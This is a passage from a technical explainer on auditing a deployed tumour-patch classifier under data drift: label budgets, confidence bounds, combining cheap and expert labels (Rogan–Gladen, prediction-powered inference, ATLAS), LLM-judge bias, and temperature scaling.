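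These are all best cases. If 3.4% of the sample were errors, Drift2Act's uncorrected bound would need about 280 labels at step 1 and about 550 at step 1,000.

### The 64-label problem

Lamaakal and colleagues give three audit sizes. Drift2Act requests 8 labels in quiet periods, 32 when its signals look unusual or the certificate is close to the threshold, and 64 when the certificate is over it. At step 1, the margin for 64 labels is

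$$\sqrt{\frac{12.31}{128}} \approx 0.31$$

Even with no errors, the certificate is 0.31, well above 0.20. The correction for window size only lowers it to 0.30. By step 1,000 the uncorrected margin is 0.45, and for an audit of eight labels it is above 1, which is too large to be a useful bound on an error rate.

If these sizes are taken literally, Drift2Act could never certify a risk of 20%, so it would go into fallback at the first step and stay there. Yet the paper reports that on Camelyon17 it intervened needlessly in only 10% of steps, so the experiments probably differed from this description. The problem is also specific to this bound. With the exact binomial check, 64 error-free labels would certify 20% at every step up to about step 220.

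Perhaps the three sizes refer to draws at each step, and the certificate pools all the labelled inputs still in the window. The pseudocode charges only for inputs that have no label yet. With eight draws per step, an input's chance of leaving the window without a label is (1 − 8/1,024)^1,024, or about 0.03%. The pool would eventually contain about 900 labels, more than enough to certify a good classifier.

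But the pool would not be a uniform sample, because older inputs would have had more chances to be selected. About 37% of the newest 128 inputs would have labels, compared with nearly all of the oldest 128. The pool would therefore underestimate the risk when patches from a new hospital began arriving. If the error rate rose from 3.4% to 32.7%, as in the earlier example, the error rate in the pool would be about 18% when the window's true risk reached 20%. The margin for 900 labels is large enough to cover that gap, so the operator would probably still notice the increase, but the paper's proof would no longer apply.

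The budget is a bigger difficulty. Labelling nearly every input would use up the 3,000 labels after just over 3,000 inputs. The paper reports a total cost of 24.6 units for its standard run, which would pay for at most 492 labels even if every other action were free.

The method in Drift2Act's pseudocode meets the uniform-sampling condition. At each step it draws a fresh sample from the whole window and reuses any labels it already has. The margin then depends on the size of that sample, which still has to be 180 to 371 rather than 64. With samples of 371, Drift2Act would label almost all of the first window within about ten steps and roughly one input per step after that. The budget would last about 2,000 steps.

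A cheaper way to pool labels is to decide at random, as each input arrives, whether to label it. If every input has a 36% chance of being labelled, the window always contains a uniform sample of about 371 labelled inputs, and the budget would cover about 8,300 inputs. The chance has to stay constant, so an operator who buys extra labels after an alarm can't simply add them to the pool. Labels used to retrain a model are also unsuitable for auditing it, because it was trained on them.

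### A better bound or a cheaper labeller

The cost of an audit is the number of labels times the price per label. The table uses the error-free counts for step 1,000 and the three label prices that Lamaakal and colleagues test.

| Method | Labels | Cost at 0.01 | Cost at 0.05 | Cost at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial check | 78 | 0.78 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Balachandran's confidence sequence | 181 | 1.81 | 9.05 | 18.10 |
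| Drift2Act's bound | 371 | 3.71 | 18.55 | 37.10 |

At the standard price of 0.05, a fresh audit with Drift2Act's bound costs more than the 12 units needed to retrain the model. With the exact check, the audit costs about a third as much as retraining, so the choice of formula can change which action looks cheapest.

A better bound saves more than a cheaper labeller if it cuts the number of labels by a larger factor than the labeller cuts the price. At step 1, the exact check needs about an eleventh as many labels as Drift2Act's bound. It costs 1.60 units at the highest price, while Drift2Act's bound costs 1.80 units at a tenth of that price. At step 1,000, the exact check needs about a fifth as many labels, so a tenfold cut in price saves more.

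The result is similar at the earlier illustration's prices of $6.67 for a specialist's label and $1.11 for a finished lay label. At step 1, 16 specialist labels would cost $107 and 180 lay labels $200. At step 1,000, 78 specialist labels would cost $520 and 371 lay labels $412. The better bound also saves money without making any label less accurate, an advantage these totals don't reflect.

### Sampling some inputs more than others

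Operators often want to look at suspicious inputs first. They can still get a valid estimate if they know each input's chance of selection and weight each result by the inverse of that chance. Suppose an operator gives 100 odd-looking patches a 50% chance of a label and the other 924 a 5% chance. Each error found among the odd patches counts as 2 errors, and each error found among the others counts as 20. The audit takes about 96 labels, and on average the weighted count equals the true number of errors in the window. Individual results can vary a lot, though, because a single error found in the rarely sampled group adds 20 to the count.

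Balachandran uses weights of this kind. Another model can select the inputs to check, and even a bad or hostile selection only wastes labels, provided every relevant input keeps a set minimum chance of being selected. However, the selection must not depend on the correct answer. If staff send a case for labelling because a user complained about the result, they already know something about the correct answer, and the estimate is biased. As a simpler safeguard, Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the budget for uniform sampling and spending the rest on targeted checks.

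A uniform sample also certifies only the average. To certify each part of the data, the operator has to sample uniformly within each one and divide the 5% among them. For eight parts, a single exact check needs 23 error-free labels per part, or 184 in total. A minority slice with 15% of the patches has only about 154 of the 1,024 in a window. Drift2Act's uncorrected bound needs at least 180 labels, so it could not certify this slice even if the operator labelled every patch in it and found no errors.

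Rare classes further increase the number of labels an audit needs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. The goal is for the list to include the correct label at a chosen rate for each class separately. With two classes, a target rate of 80% and 95% confidence, the paper's method needs at least 20 labelled examples of each class before it can give a useful result. If only 5% of patches were tumour, a pathologist would need to read about 400 random patches to find 20 tumour patches.

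### Buying labels when something looks wrong

MLDEMON, the method by Ginart and colleagues, uses a detector to adjust how often it buys labels. The detector scores how unusual the latest inputs are. MLDEMON then ranks that score against all earlier scores and converts the rank into a waiting time until the next label, with shorter waits for more unusual inputs.

The budget sets the shortest wait between labels. In the experiments, MLDEMON could request labels for at most 15% of inputs, or about one in seven. It estimates accuracy by averaging over the latest 15 labels, and the longest wait depends on how much error the operator will tolerate in that estimate. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above a threshold, the wait can be longer when the estimate is far from the threshold.

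Ginart and colleagues scored each method on the eight data streams mentioned earlier, using three measures of error. MLDEMON had the best score in 19 of the 24 comparisons and was at most 22% behind the best in the others. The alarm-only method, which buys labels only after an alarm, was on average 62% worse than the best method. When labels were scarce, MLDEMON's average error was about 20% lower than the alarm-only method's for the same number of labels.

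They also varied the price of a label. The table shows the combined loss, cQ + R, averaged over the eight streams, where R is the average error in the accuracy estimate.

| Method | Price 0.25 | Price 0.5 | Price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLDEMON | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.101 |
| Labels only after an alarm | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.171 |

When the price of labels quadruples, the loss rises by about 15% for the first two methods and by 32% for the fixed schedule, so good timing matters more when labels are expensive. The alarm-only method still has the worst guarantee, because if the detector misses a change, the operator may never buy the labels that would reveal it.

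The theory also shows that the number of labels needed rises steeply with precision. Suppose accuracy can change by at most Δ per step and the operator wants to know it to within ε. One estimate takes about 1/ε² labels and goes out of date after about ε/Δ steps, so the operator needs about Δ/ε³ labels per step. Halving ε multiplies that number by eight. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above or below a threshold, and accuracy drifts as a random walk, halving ε multiplies the number by four on average.

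MLDEMON estimates accuracy but does not issue a certificate. Its guarantee limits the expected error and assumes gradual drift, but a hospital may replace a scanner overnight. With only 15 labels per estimate, its formula allows a wait only if the operator tolerates an error of more than about 26 percentage points. The experimental results are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is. The analysis also assumes that experts answer immediately and are always right.

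### Labelling only disagreements

Balachandran's method checks whether an adapted or retrained model is worse than the old version by running both on the same inputs. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling those inputs doesn't help compare them. If the two versions disagree on 0.6% of inputs, the new version's error rate can be at most 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, whatever the correct labels are.

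The operator estimates from unlabelled inputs how often the old and new versions disagree. If the upper bound on this rate is below the tolerated increase in error, the new version passes without labels. Otherwise, the operator labels a random sample of the inputs on which the versions disagree. The new version then passes if the upper bound on the increase in error is below the tolerance, and the method raises an alarm if the lower bound is above zero.

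If the two versions disagree on a share ρ of inputs, measuring the difference to within ε takes about ρ/ε² inputs. An operator who labels only the inputs where the versions disagree needs labels for a share ρ of these, or one in twenty if ρ is 5%, instead of all of them. Balachandran proves that no valid method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

To test the method, Balachandran built 785 pairs of old and new models with known true error rates and replayed streams of data through them. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the disagreement rate was too high to avoid labelling, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the operator labelled inputs uniformly. In a separate comparison with other methods, updates with a disagreement rate of at most 1% needed a median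 of zero labels, compared with 1,476 with uniform labelling.

Many of the harmless updates were minor, such as retraining with a different random seed or storing the model's numbers less precisely. If a model were adapted to a new scanner, its predictions would probably differ from its predecessor's more often, so auditing it would take more labels.

Drift during the audit can also make the bounds unreliable. They are supposed to fail in at most 5% of audits. Under simulated drift, they failed to contain the current average difference in 6.4% of audits when the change was smooth and 15.9% when it came in bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced failures to 0.01% of these shorter windows for smooth drift and 6.5% for bursts.

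The method can also pass a new version when both versions are unsafe. If a new stain makes them wrong on the same patches, they agree, and the difference between them is zero. An operator could combine this test with a certificate for the old version. If the old version's risk is certified to be at most 15% on current data and the new version is at most one percentage point worse, the new version's risk is at most 16%. But after drift, the operator has to buy labels to renew the certificate.

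### What unlabelled data cannot certify

The earlier example of two hospitals with identical images also shows that an auditor can't certify a useful bound on the classifier's error rate from unlabelled inputs without assuming some limit on how the data may have changed. The classifier's answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the only upper bound that holds in both cases is 100%.

Han and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction sets. For example, suppose pathologists count only large clusters of abnormal cells as tumour in one world, but also count tiny clusters in another. The old labelled data and the new images are identical in the two worlds, so any method without new labels produces the same prediction sets in both. To include "tumour" often enough in the second world, the method has to include it for many patches with tiny clusters, which makes those sets larger than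 necessary in the first world.

Assumptions about the drift can remove this limit. If the drift is purely covariate, the operator can reweight old labelled examples to match the new mix of inputs. This requires old examples that resemble the new ones, which may not exist if every image from a new scanner looks different. The operator could instead assume that only the class frequencies have changed, while tumour and normal tissue each look the same as before. Han and colleagues found that thresholds set separately for each class on old data still gave close to the intended rate under this kind of drift. The operator still needs a reason to believe that the drift is of this kind.

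## Correcting cheap labels with a few expert labels

### How labelling errors distort an audit

A labeller who checks a classifier can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Let θ be the classifier's true error rate, s₁ the share of its wrong answers that the labeller marks as wrong, and s₀ the share of its right answers that the labeller marks as right. Statisticians call s₁ the labeller's sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. On average, the audit will show an error rate of

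$$a = s_1\theta + (1-s_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a labeller sorts patches into tumour and normal, and gets 5% of them wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes. With only two categories, every labelling mistake makes a right answer look wrong or a wrong answer look right, so both shares are 0.95. A true error rate of 10% would then appear as 14% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05). The distortion is proportionally larger for a good classifier. The tumour classifier's 3.4% error rate at its original hospitals would appear as 8.1%. With the 20% threshold, the operator would withdraw any classifier with a true error rate above 16.7%.

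By contrast, the measured error rate is too low when reviewers see the classifier's answers and go along with them. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers and reject none of the right ones, a true error rate of 25% is measured as 15%, which passes a 20% threshold. Even the 32.7% error rate at the new hospital would be measured as 19.6% and pass.

More cheap labels do not fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The classifier with a true error rate of 25% appears to have a rate of 15% under cheap labels. It passes the exact binomial check described earlier 22% of the time with 50 of these labels and more than 99% of the time with 1,000, so buying more of them makes the unsafe classifier more likely to stay in service.

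### Having experts reread a sample

Errors in cheap labels can be corrected by having experts relabel a random part of a large, cheaply labelled sample. Tenenbein developed the statistics for this two-stage design in 1970. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, applied it to Norwegian employment figures, where government registers gave a cheap but unreliable record of who belonged to the labour force and interviews gave accurate answers for a sample of people.

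For an audit, the method splits the sample by what the cheap labeller said. Suppose the labeller checks N of the classifier's answers and marks N₁ as wrong and N₀ as right. Experts reread some of each group and find that a share w₁ of the first group and a share w₀ of the second are really wrong. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{N_1}{N}w_1 + \frac{N_0}{N}w_0$$

Say the reviewers who accept 40% of wrong answers check 1,000 patches and mark 150 of the classifier's answers as wrong. An expert rereads a random 100 of these patches. In a typical sample, the reviewers had marked 15 of the 100 as wrong, and the expert agrees on all 15. The expert also finds that the classifier got 10 of the other 85 wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.15 × 15/15 + 0.85 × 10/85, or 25%, which is correct.

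The gain in precision depends on how closely the two labels agree. If n is the number of items that experts reread, the variance of the estimate in large samples is

$$\theta(1-\theta)\left[\frac{1-K}{n}+\frac{K}{N}\right]$$

where K is the squared correlation between the cheap and expert judgements. If K is 1, the cheap labels are as good as expert labels, and if K is 0, they add nothing. In three numerical examples that Swensen constructed, with a register much larger than the survey, K was 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77. Using the register cut the variance of the estimated change between two dates to 60%, 49% and 23% of what separate surveys alone would give.

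In the example with 1,000 patches, K is about 0.53, and the estimate is as precise as one from 191 expert labels alone. Whether combining labels saves money depends on their prices and on how many of each kind the operator buys. If an expert label costs ten times as much as a cheap one, 100 expert and 1,000 cheap labels cost as much as 200 expert labels, which would have given a slightly more precise estimate. With 300 expert labels and the same 1,000 cheap ones, the cost rises to that of 400 expert labels, but the estimate is as precise as one from about 477.

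### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator already knows the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, solving the first equation for θ gives the true error rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{a+s_0-1}{s_0+s_1-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease, and gave this correction. Here the "disease" is a wrong answer from the classifier and the "test" is the cheap label. For the labeller who errs on 5% of patches, a measured error rate of 14% becomes (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 10%. For the reviewers who accept 40% of wrong answers, a measured error rate of 15% becomes 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

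Researchers still use the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a language model to classify pairs of criticisms from different reviewers as similar or not. The model's estimated sensitivity was 87.1% and its estimated specificity was 96.8%. With those figures, a raw rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but a raw rate of 5% falls to about 2%. False alarms can make up most of an auditor's count when the thing being counted is rare.

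The denominator, s₀ + s₁ − 1, is a measure of test quality called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one who guesses. Dividing by J magnifies sampling error, by about 1.1 times when J is 0.9 and by five times when J is 0.2. If the operator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a small sample, the errors in those estimates add to the total error. Epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that the corrected figure can be further from the truth on average than the raw one, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026).

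### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the cheap labels' average bias directly. The operator takes the error rate according to the cheap labels, then subtracts the average difference between cheap and expert judgements on a random sample that has both:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(G_j - H_j)$$

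G is 1 if the cheap labeller marks the classifier's answer as wrong and 0 otherwise, and H is the expert's judgement on the same scale. The first sum covers n inputs with only a cheap label, and the second covers m inputs with both labels. If the cheap labeller marks 15% of answers as wrong in each sample, and the expert marks 25% as wrong in the second, the estimated error rate is 15% + (25% − 15%) = 25%.

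The estimate is correct on average whatever errors the cheap labeller makes, as long as the experts judge a random sample of the same current data. This holds even if the labeller makes the same mistakes as the classifier or does badly on one stain. The method's name comes from its usual setting, in which the cheap labels are a model's predictions.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the cheap labels a weight λ, which in practice is usually between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the operator uses only the experts' average. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods for evaluations in which a language model grades other models' answers. They proved that even the unweighted version (λ = 1) has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, if the operator estimates the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from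 the same expert labels.

The table applies their formulas to a classifier with a true error rate of 10% and a labeller who makes independent errors on 5% of patches. The operator has 1,000 patches with only a cheap label and 100 with both a cheap and an expert label. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, in percentage points.

| Method | Average reading | Standard error |
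|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels alone | 14% | 1.1 |
| Expert labels alone | 10% | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 10% | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 10% | 2.0 |

Using the cheap labels alone gives the smallest standard error, but it is the only method whose average is wrong. Tenenbein's 1970 estimator also has a standard error of 2.0 points here. For yes-or-no judgements, it is as precise as the weighted method in large samples.

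The Rogan–Gladen estimator has one practical advantage. The operator can take the sensitivity and specificity from an earlier study instead of buying new expert labels. If those figures were exactly right, the standard error in this example would be only 1.2 points. The last part of this section shows what happens if they are out of date.

### The best share of expert labels

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives how many of the cheap labels an expert should check on a fixed budget. Every input gets a cheap label at price c_g, and each has a chance p of also getting an expert label at price c_h. When an expert disagrees with the cheap label, the correction counts 1/p times to account for the inputs that no expert checked.

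Let V be the variance of the expert judgement, and M the mean squared difference between the cheap and expert judgements. For yes-or-no judgements, V is θ(1 − θ) and M is simply the share of inputs on which the two disagree. After T inputs, the expected squared error and the cost are

$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{T}\left(V-M+\frac{M}{p}\right), \qquad \text{Cost} = T(c_h p + c_g)$$

More inputs reduce the error and raise the cost in the same proportion. Multiplying the two therefore removes T and leaves a quantity that depends only on p:

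$$c_h(V-M)\,p + \frac{c_g M}{p} + c_h M + c_g(V-M)$$

The first term grows with p because expert labels cost money. The second shrinks because more expert checks make the correction less noisy. The last two terms do not depend on p. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

The operator should use a larger share of expert labels when the price gap between cheap and expert labels is smaller or when cheap labels are wrong more often. The expert share depends on the square root of the price ratio, so if the gap grows from tenfold to hundredfold, the share should fall to about a third of what it was.

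Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate (V = 0.09) and an expert label costs ten times as much as a cheap one. Then p is about 0.35 if the cheap labeller disagrees with the expert on 5% of inputs (M = 0.05), and about 0.11 if they disagree on 1% (M = 0.01). The table shows the labels the operator has to buy for a standard error of one percentage point, with costs in units of one expert label.

| Plan | Cheap labels | Expert labels | Cost | Saving |
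|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0 | 900 | 900 | – |
| Labeller wrong on 5% | 1,814 | 641 | 823 | 9% |
| The same, best weight | 1,936 | 494 | 688 | 24% |
| Labeller wrong on 1% | 1,694 | 189 | 359 | 60% |
| The same, best weight | 1,672 | 179 | 346 | 62% |

The rows with the best weight use the weighted version from the paper's appendix and assume that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Weighting makes a big difference for the less accurate labeller, who marks 14% of the classifier's answers as wrong. Only 9.5% of all answers are both marked as wrong and actually wrong, so about 68% of these marks are right and the best weight is 0.68. In effect, weighting reduces M from 0.05 to about 0.036. The better labeller's marks are right 92% of the time, so discounting them helps little.

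Even if cheap labels were free, the operator would still need enough expert labels to measure how the two differ, so the saving could not exceed 1 − M/V. Without weighting, this limit is 44% for the labeller who errs on 5% of inputs and 89% for the one who errs on 1%. An operator whose labeller is already fairly cheap may therefore gain more from improving accuracy than from negotiating a lower price.

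### When to buy only expert labels

In the solution of Angelopoulos and colleagues, p reaches 1 when M is at least V × c_h / (c_h + c_g), which is 0.082 in the example. Every input should then get an expert label. However, this rule assumes that the operator pays for a cheap label on every input in any case. An operator who can skip the cheap labels altogether should do so sooner, when

$$M > V\left(\frac{c_h-c_g}{c_h+c_g}\right)^2$$

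This follows from comparing the cost of the best mixture with the cost of expert labels alone. In the example, the limit is 0.060. With M = 0.07, the first rule still gives a mixture with expert labels on 59% of inputs, but it costs 6% more than buying only expert labels. Weighting lets cheap labels save money at higher error rates. If mistakes are independent, they do so until the labeller is wrong on about 12% of inputs, compared with 6% without weighting.

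The price gap can also be too small for mixing cheap and expert labels to save much. In the earlier illustration, a specialist's label cost six times as much as a finished lay label. At that ratio, with a lay labeller who errs on 5% of inputs, the unweighted mixture would cost about 3% more than experts alone, and the weighted mixture would cost about 10% less.

The limit also depends on the classifier's error rate. At the original hospitals, where the tumour classifier errs on 3.4% of patches, V is only 0.033, and at a tenfold price gap the labeller is worth paying only if they disagree with the expert on less than about 2.2% of patches. At the new hospital, where the classifier errs on 32.7%, the limit is nearly 15%. Cheap labels are least useful for confirming that a good classifier is still good, and more useful for measuring how bad a failing one has become, provided the labeller is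 more accurate than the classifier on the new images.

All of these methods also treat the expert's judgement as correct, so the audit estimates how often this group of experts would disagree with the classifier. If experts independently err on 2% of patches, a classifier with a true error rate of 10% will appear to have an error rate of 11.6%, however many expert labels the operator buys.

### Sending the hard cases to experts

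The formula gives every input the same chance of an expert label. If the cheap labeller is much worse on some inputs than on others, the operator can do better by varying that chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance should be proportional to the square root of the labeller's expected squared error on each input, capped at 1.

Suppose the labeller in the example mislabels 1% of easy patches and 9% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so the average error rate is still 5%. The operator would send about 16% of the easy patches and 47% of the hard ones to an expert, and the saving would rise from 9% to 23% even without weighting. As with the weighted sampling described earlier, a wrong guess about which patches are hard does not bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate less precise than random sampling would.

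The researchers tested both policies on real data. One task was to estimate how often GPT-4 gave a better answer than Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of side-by-side comparisons of language models. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model, and the majority of ten judgements by another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, stood in for the expert. To reduce the typical error to five percentage points, the policy that favoured hard cases needed about 40% of the budget needed when using the expert alone.

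In another task, people judged whether an answer was correct and supported by a document, and a language model served as the cheap rater. Combining their labels again gave better estimates for the same money. But choosing hard cases for people to label worked little better than choosing cases at random, because the model's confidence varied little and was not a reliable sign of its errors. The cheap rater was a machine in all of the paper's experiments.

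These policies also depend on V and M, which the operator doesn't know in advance. The researchers either borrowed the values from a similar dataset or paid for expert labels on the first 200 inputs. Those labels also count towards the estimate, but 200 is more than the 78 error-free labels that the exact check needs at step 1,000. The operator may also have to estimate V and M again after drift. For a quick decision about whether to keep a classifier running, a small audit by experts alone can be simpler and cheaper.

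### Labelling every item to a set standard

Sometimes an operator needs a correct label for each item rather than an average, for instance to retrain the classifier. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) introduces a way to combine cheap and expert labels so that, with a chosen probability, at most a chosen share of the final labels is wrong.

Each cheap label comes with an uncertainty score. Experts first label a random sample, which the method uses to calculate, for every possible cut-off score, an upper bound on the error rate that would remain if the operator trusted all cheap labels below it. The method then picks the lowest cut-off at which this bound exceeds the tolerated error rate. Experts label everything at or above that cut-off, and the operator keeps the cheap labels for the rest. The guarantee on the error rate holds even if the scores are poor,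 but the operator then has to buy more expert labels.

The table shows results with at most 5% wrong labels and 95% confidence. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the cheap labels for the three text tasks, and ResNet-152, an image classifier, supplied them for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Task | Errors with machine labels alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% |
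| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% |

ResNet-152 made more mistakes on the photographs than GPT-4o made on misinformation, yet it saved more than three times as large a share of the expert labels. This is probably because its uncertainty scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's scores came from prompting it for its confidence. When Candès and colleagues instead accepted every GPT-4o label with an uncertainty score below 10%, about 10% of the final labels on global warming and 7% of those on misinformation were wrong, both above the 5% target.

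A program that learned whether to use GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article saved 42% of the expert labels on political bias, compared with 14% and 8% for the two models used separately. The method also accepts labels from crowd workers, and one version accounts for each source's price, but all the cheap labels in the experiments came from machines.

If up to 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, an audit that uses it could measure an error rate up to five points too high or too low. An operator with a 20% threshold would therefore have to withdraw any classifier with a measured error rate above 15%. Experts also had to label between 40% and 86% of the items in these four tasks. An operator who only wants the average can get it from a much smaller random sample.

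### Expert audits of existing labels

The savings from the expert-share formula apply to the variance of an estimate. A certificate, the upper bound on risk, needs more care because the corrections can be large. With expert labels on 11% of inputs, a single disagreement between the cheap and expert labels can count as about +9 or −8 errors, whereas an ordinary expert label counts as 0 or 1. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows with the range of possible values, so it would be about 17 times as wide as with expert labels on the same number of inputs. A useful certificate from mixed labels needs a bound that gets tighter when large corrections are rare.

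*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that uses such a bound. It starts with a fixed dataset in which every record already has a label, and experts check records one at a time. ATLAS groups the records by label and by other information, such as which camera took the picture. It uses the checks so far to predict how many labels in each group are wrong. It then tends to choose the next record from a large group with uncertain labels. It uses the expert's answer to correct the prediction, weighting the correction to account for the record's chance of selection. The result is a confidence sequence, so the auditor can stop at any time.

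An operator could use the same method to audit a classifier by treating the classifier's answers as the existing labels. The share of wrong labels is then the classifier's error rate.

The main case study used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The table shows the median number of expert checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The third column shows results for the ATLAS bound and predictions with records selected at random. The last column shows results for an earlier confidence sequence, also with random selection.

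| Dataset | ATLAS | ATLAS, random selection | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 |

In Kenya, the better bound and predictions account for over 90% of the saving, and the choice of records accounts for the rest. On CleanCoNLL, another method had a lower median, 233 checks, but a quarter of its runs did not reach the target within 5,000 checks.

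Choosing which records experts check matters more when some mistakes are worse than others. The Kenyan data feed into a diversity score that can determine payments to landowners. The score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 after expert checks. Mistaking cattle for a lion can add a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species changes little. For scores like this, ATLAS needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than random selection. A hospital that considers a missed tumour worse than a false alarm could choose cases for its pathologists to check in the same way.

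Lin and colleagues also tried a version that relies on a statistical model of the mistakes. It needed a median of only 250 checks for the Kenyan diversity score. The interval contained the true score at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs, but throughout the run in only 71. Operators who watched the interval after every batch and acted as soon as it looked safe would have less protection than the 95.5% figure would lead them to expect.

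### When the labeller's accuracy drifts too

A new scanner or stain can make both cheap labellers and the classifier less accurate. Estimates of the labellers' sensitivity and specificity from before the change may then be wrong when the operator most needs them.

Suppose the labeller's sensitivity and specificity were both 95% at the original hospitals. With the new stain, the labeller notices only 60% of the classifier's mistakes, while specificity stays at 95%. If the classifier's true error rate is now 25%, the cheap labels give an estimate of 18.8%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old figures lowers this to 15.3%, which is even further from the true rate, because the formula removes false alarms but does not account for the extra missed errors.

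Fiedler studied a closely related problem in evaluations where one language model judges the answers of others. Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model can bias the corrected figures, because the judge may be better at spotting some models' mistakes than others'. Fiedler shows that this bias grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If J is 0.3, an unexplained change of three points in the raw figure becomes a change of ten points in the corrected figure.

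In one simulation, the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model and up to 0.6 on the second. When this gap was largest, the shared correction gave a more biased comparison than the raw judgements did, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference between the models less often.

Fiedler then tried real exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an estimated J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for another's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models could make the more accurate model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

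Prediction-powered inference avoids this bias if the operator buys new expert labels on the current data. In the example with the new stain, the estimate would still centre on 25%, so the audit would remain sound. But the labeller now disagrees with the expert on nearly 14% of patches, and if the operator keeps the old expert share of 35%, the mixture costs about 6% more than expert labels alone.

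The operator loses this protection by reusing an old correction. At the original hospitals, where the true error rate was 10%, the cheap labels overestimated it by four percentage points. Subtracting four points from the new cheap-label estimate of 18.8% gives 14.8%, which is almost as misleading as the Rogan–Gladen figure. Label delay causes a milder version of the same problem, because even the latest correction is slightly out of date.

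Fiedler recommends measuring J separately in each setting and checking whether the difference could be zero before using the same correction across settings. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J between the two models ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero but also differences large enough to ruin a shared correction.

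The check is especially weak for sensitivity when the sample is small, because sensitivity is measured only on the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier errs on 10% of inputs, a sample of 100 expert-labelled inputs will include only about ten of its mistakes. If the cheap labeller caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 26% to 88%. An operator could therefore need several hundred expert labels to show that a cheap labeller is still reliable, which may be more than experts would need to audit the classifier directly.

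## Recalibration and test-time adaptation

Lamaakal and colleagues set the cost of recalibration at 0.2 units and adaptation at 1.0, while a fresh audit with Drift2Act's bound can cost 18.55. An operator who is short of money might therefore try to repair the classifier without first measuring its error rate. That makes sense only if the repair is reliable or reveals the error rate along the way.

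### Temperature scaling

A classifier's network gives each category a score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate, divides every score by the same positive number T before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_k is the score for category k and p_k is the resulting probability. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together and lowers the classifier's confidence.

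Suppose the tumour classifier scores its chosen category three points above the other on every patch in a sample. Its stated confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95.3%. A pathologist labels 100 of the patches and finds that the classifier got 80 right, so it is overconfident. The operator tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty, where the penalty for a patch is −ln of the probability given to the correct label.

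| T | Stated confidence | Average penalty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.649 | 20% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 0.501 | 20% |
| 2.16 | 80.0% | 0.500 | 20% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 0.513 | 20% |

The best temperature is 2.16, which makes the stated confidence match the accuracy. The error rate is 20% at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which is highest.

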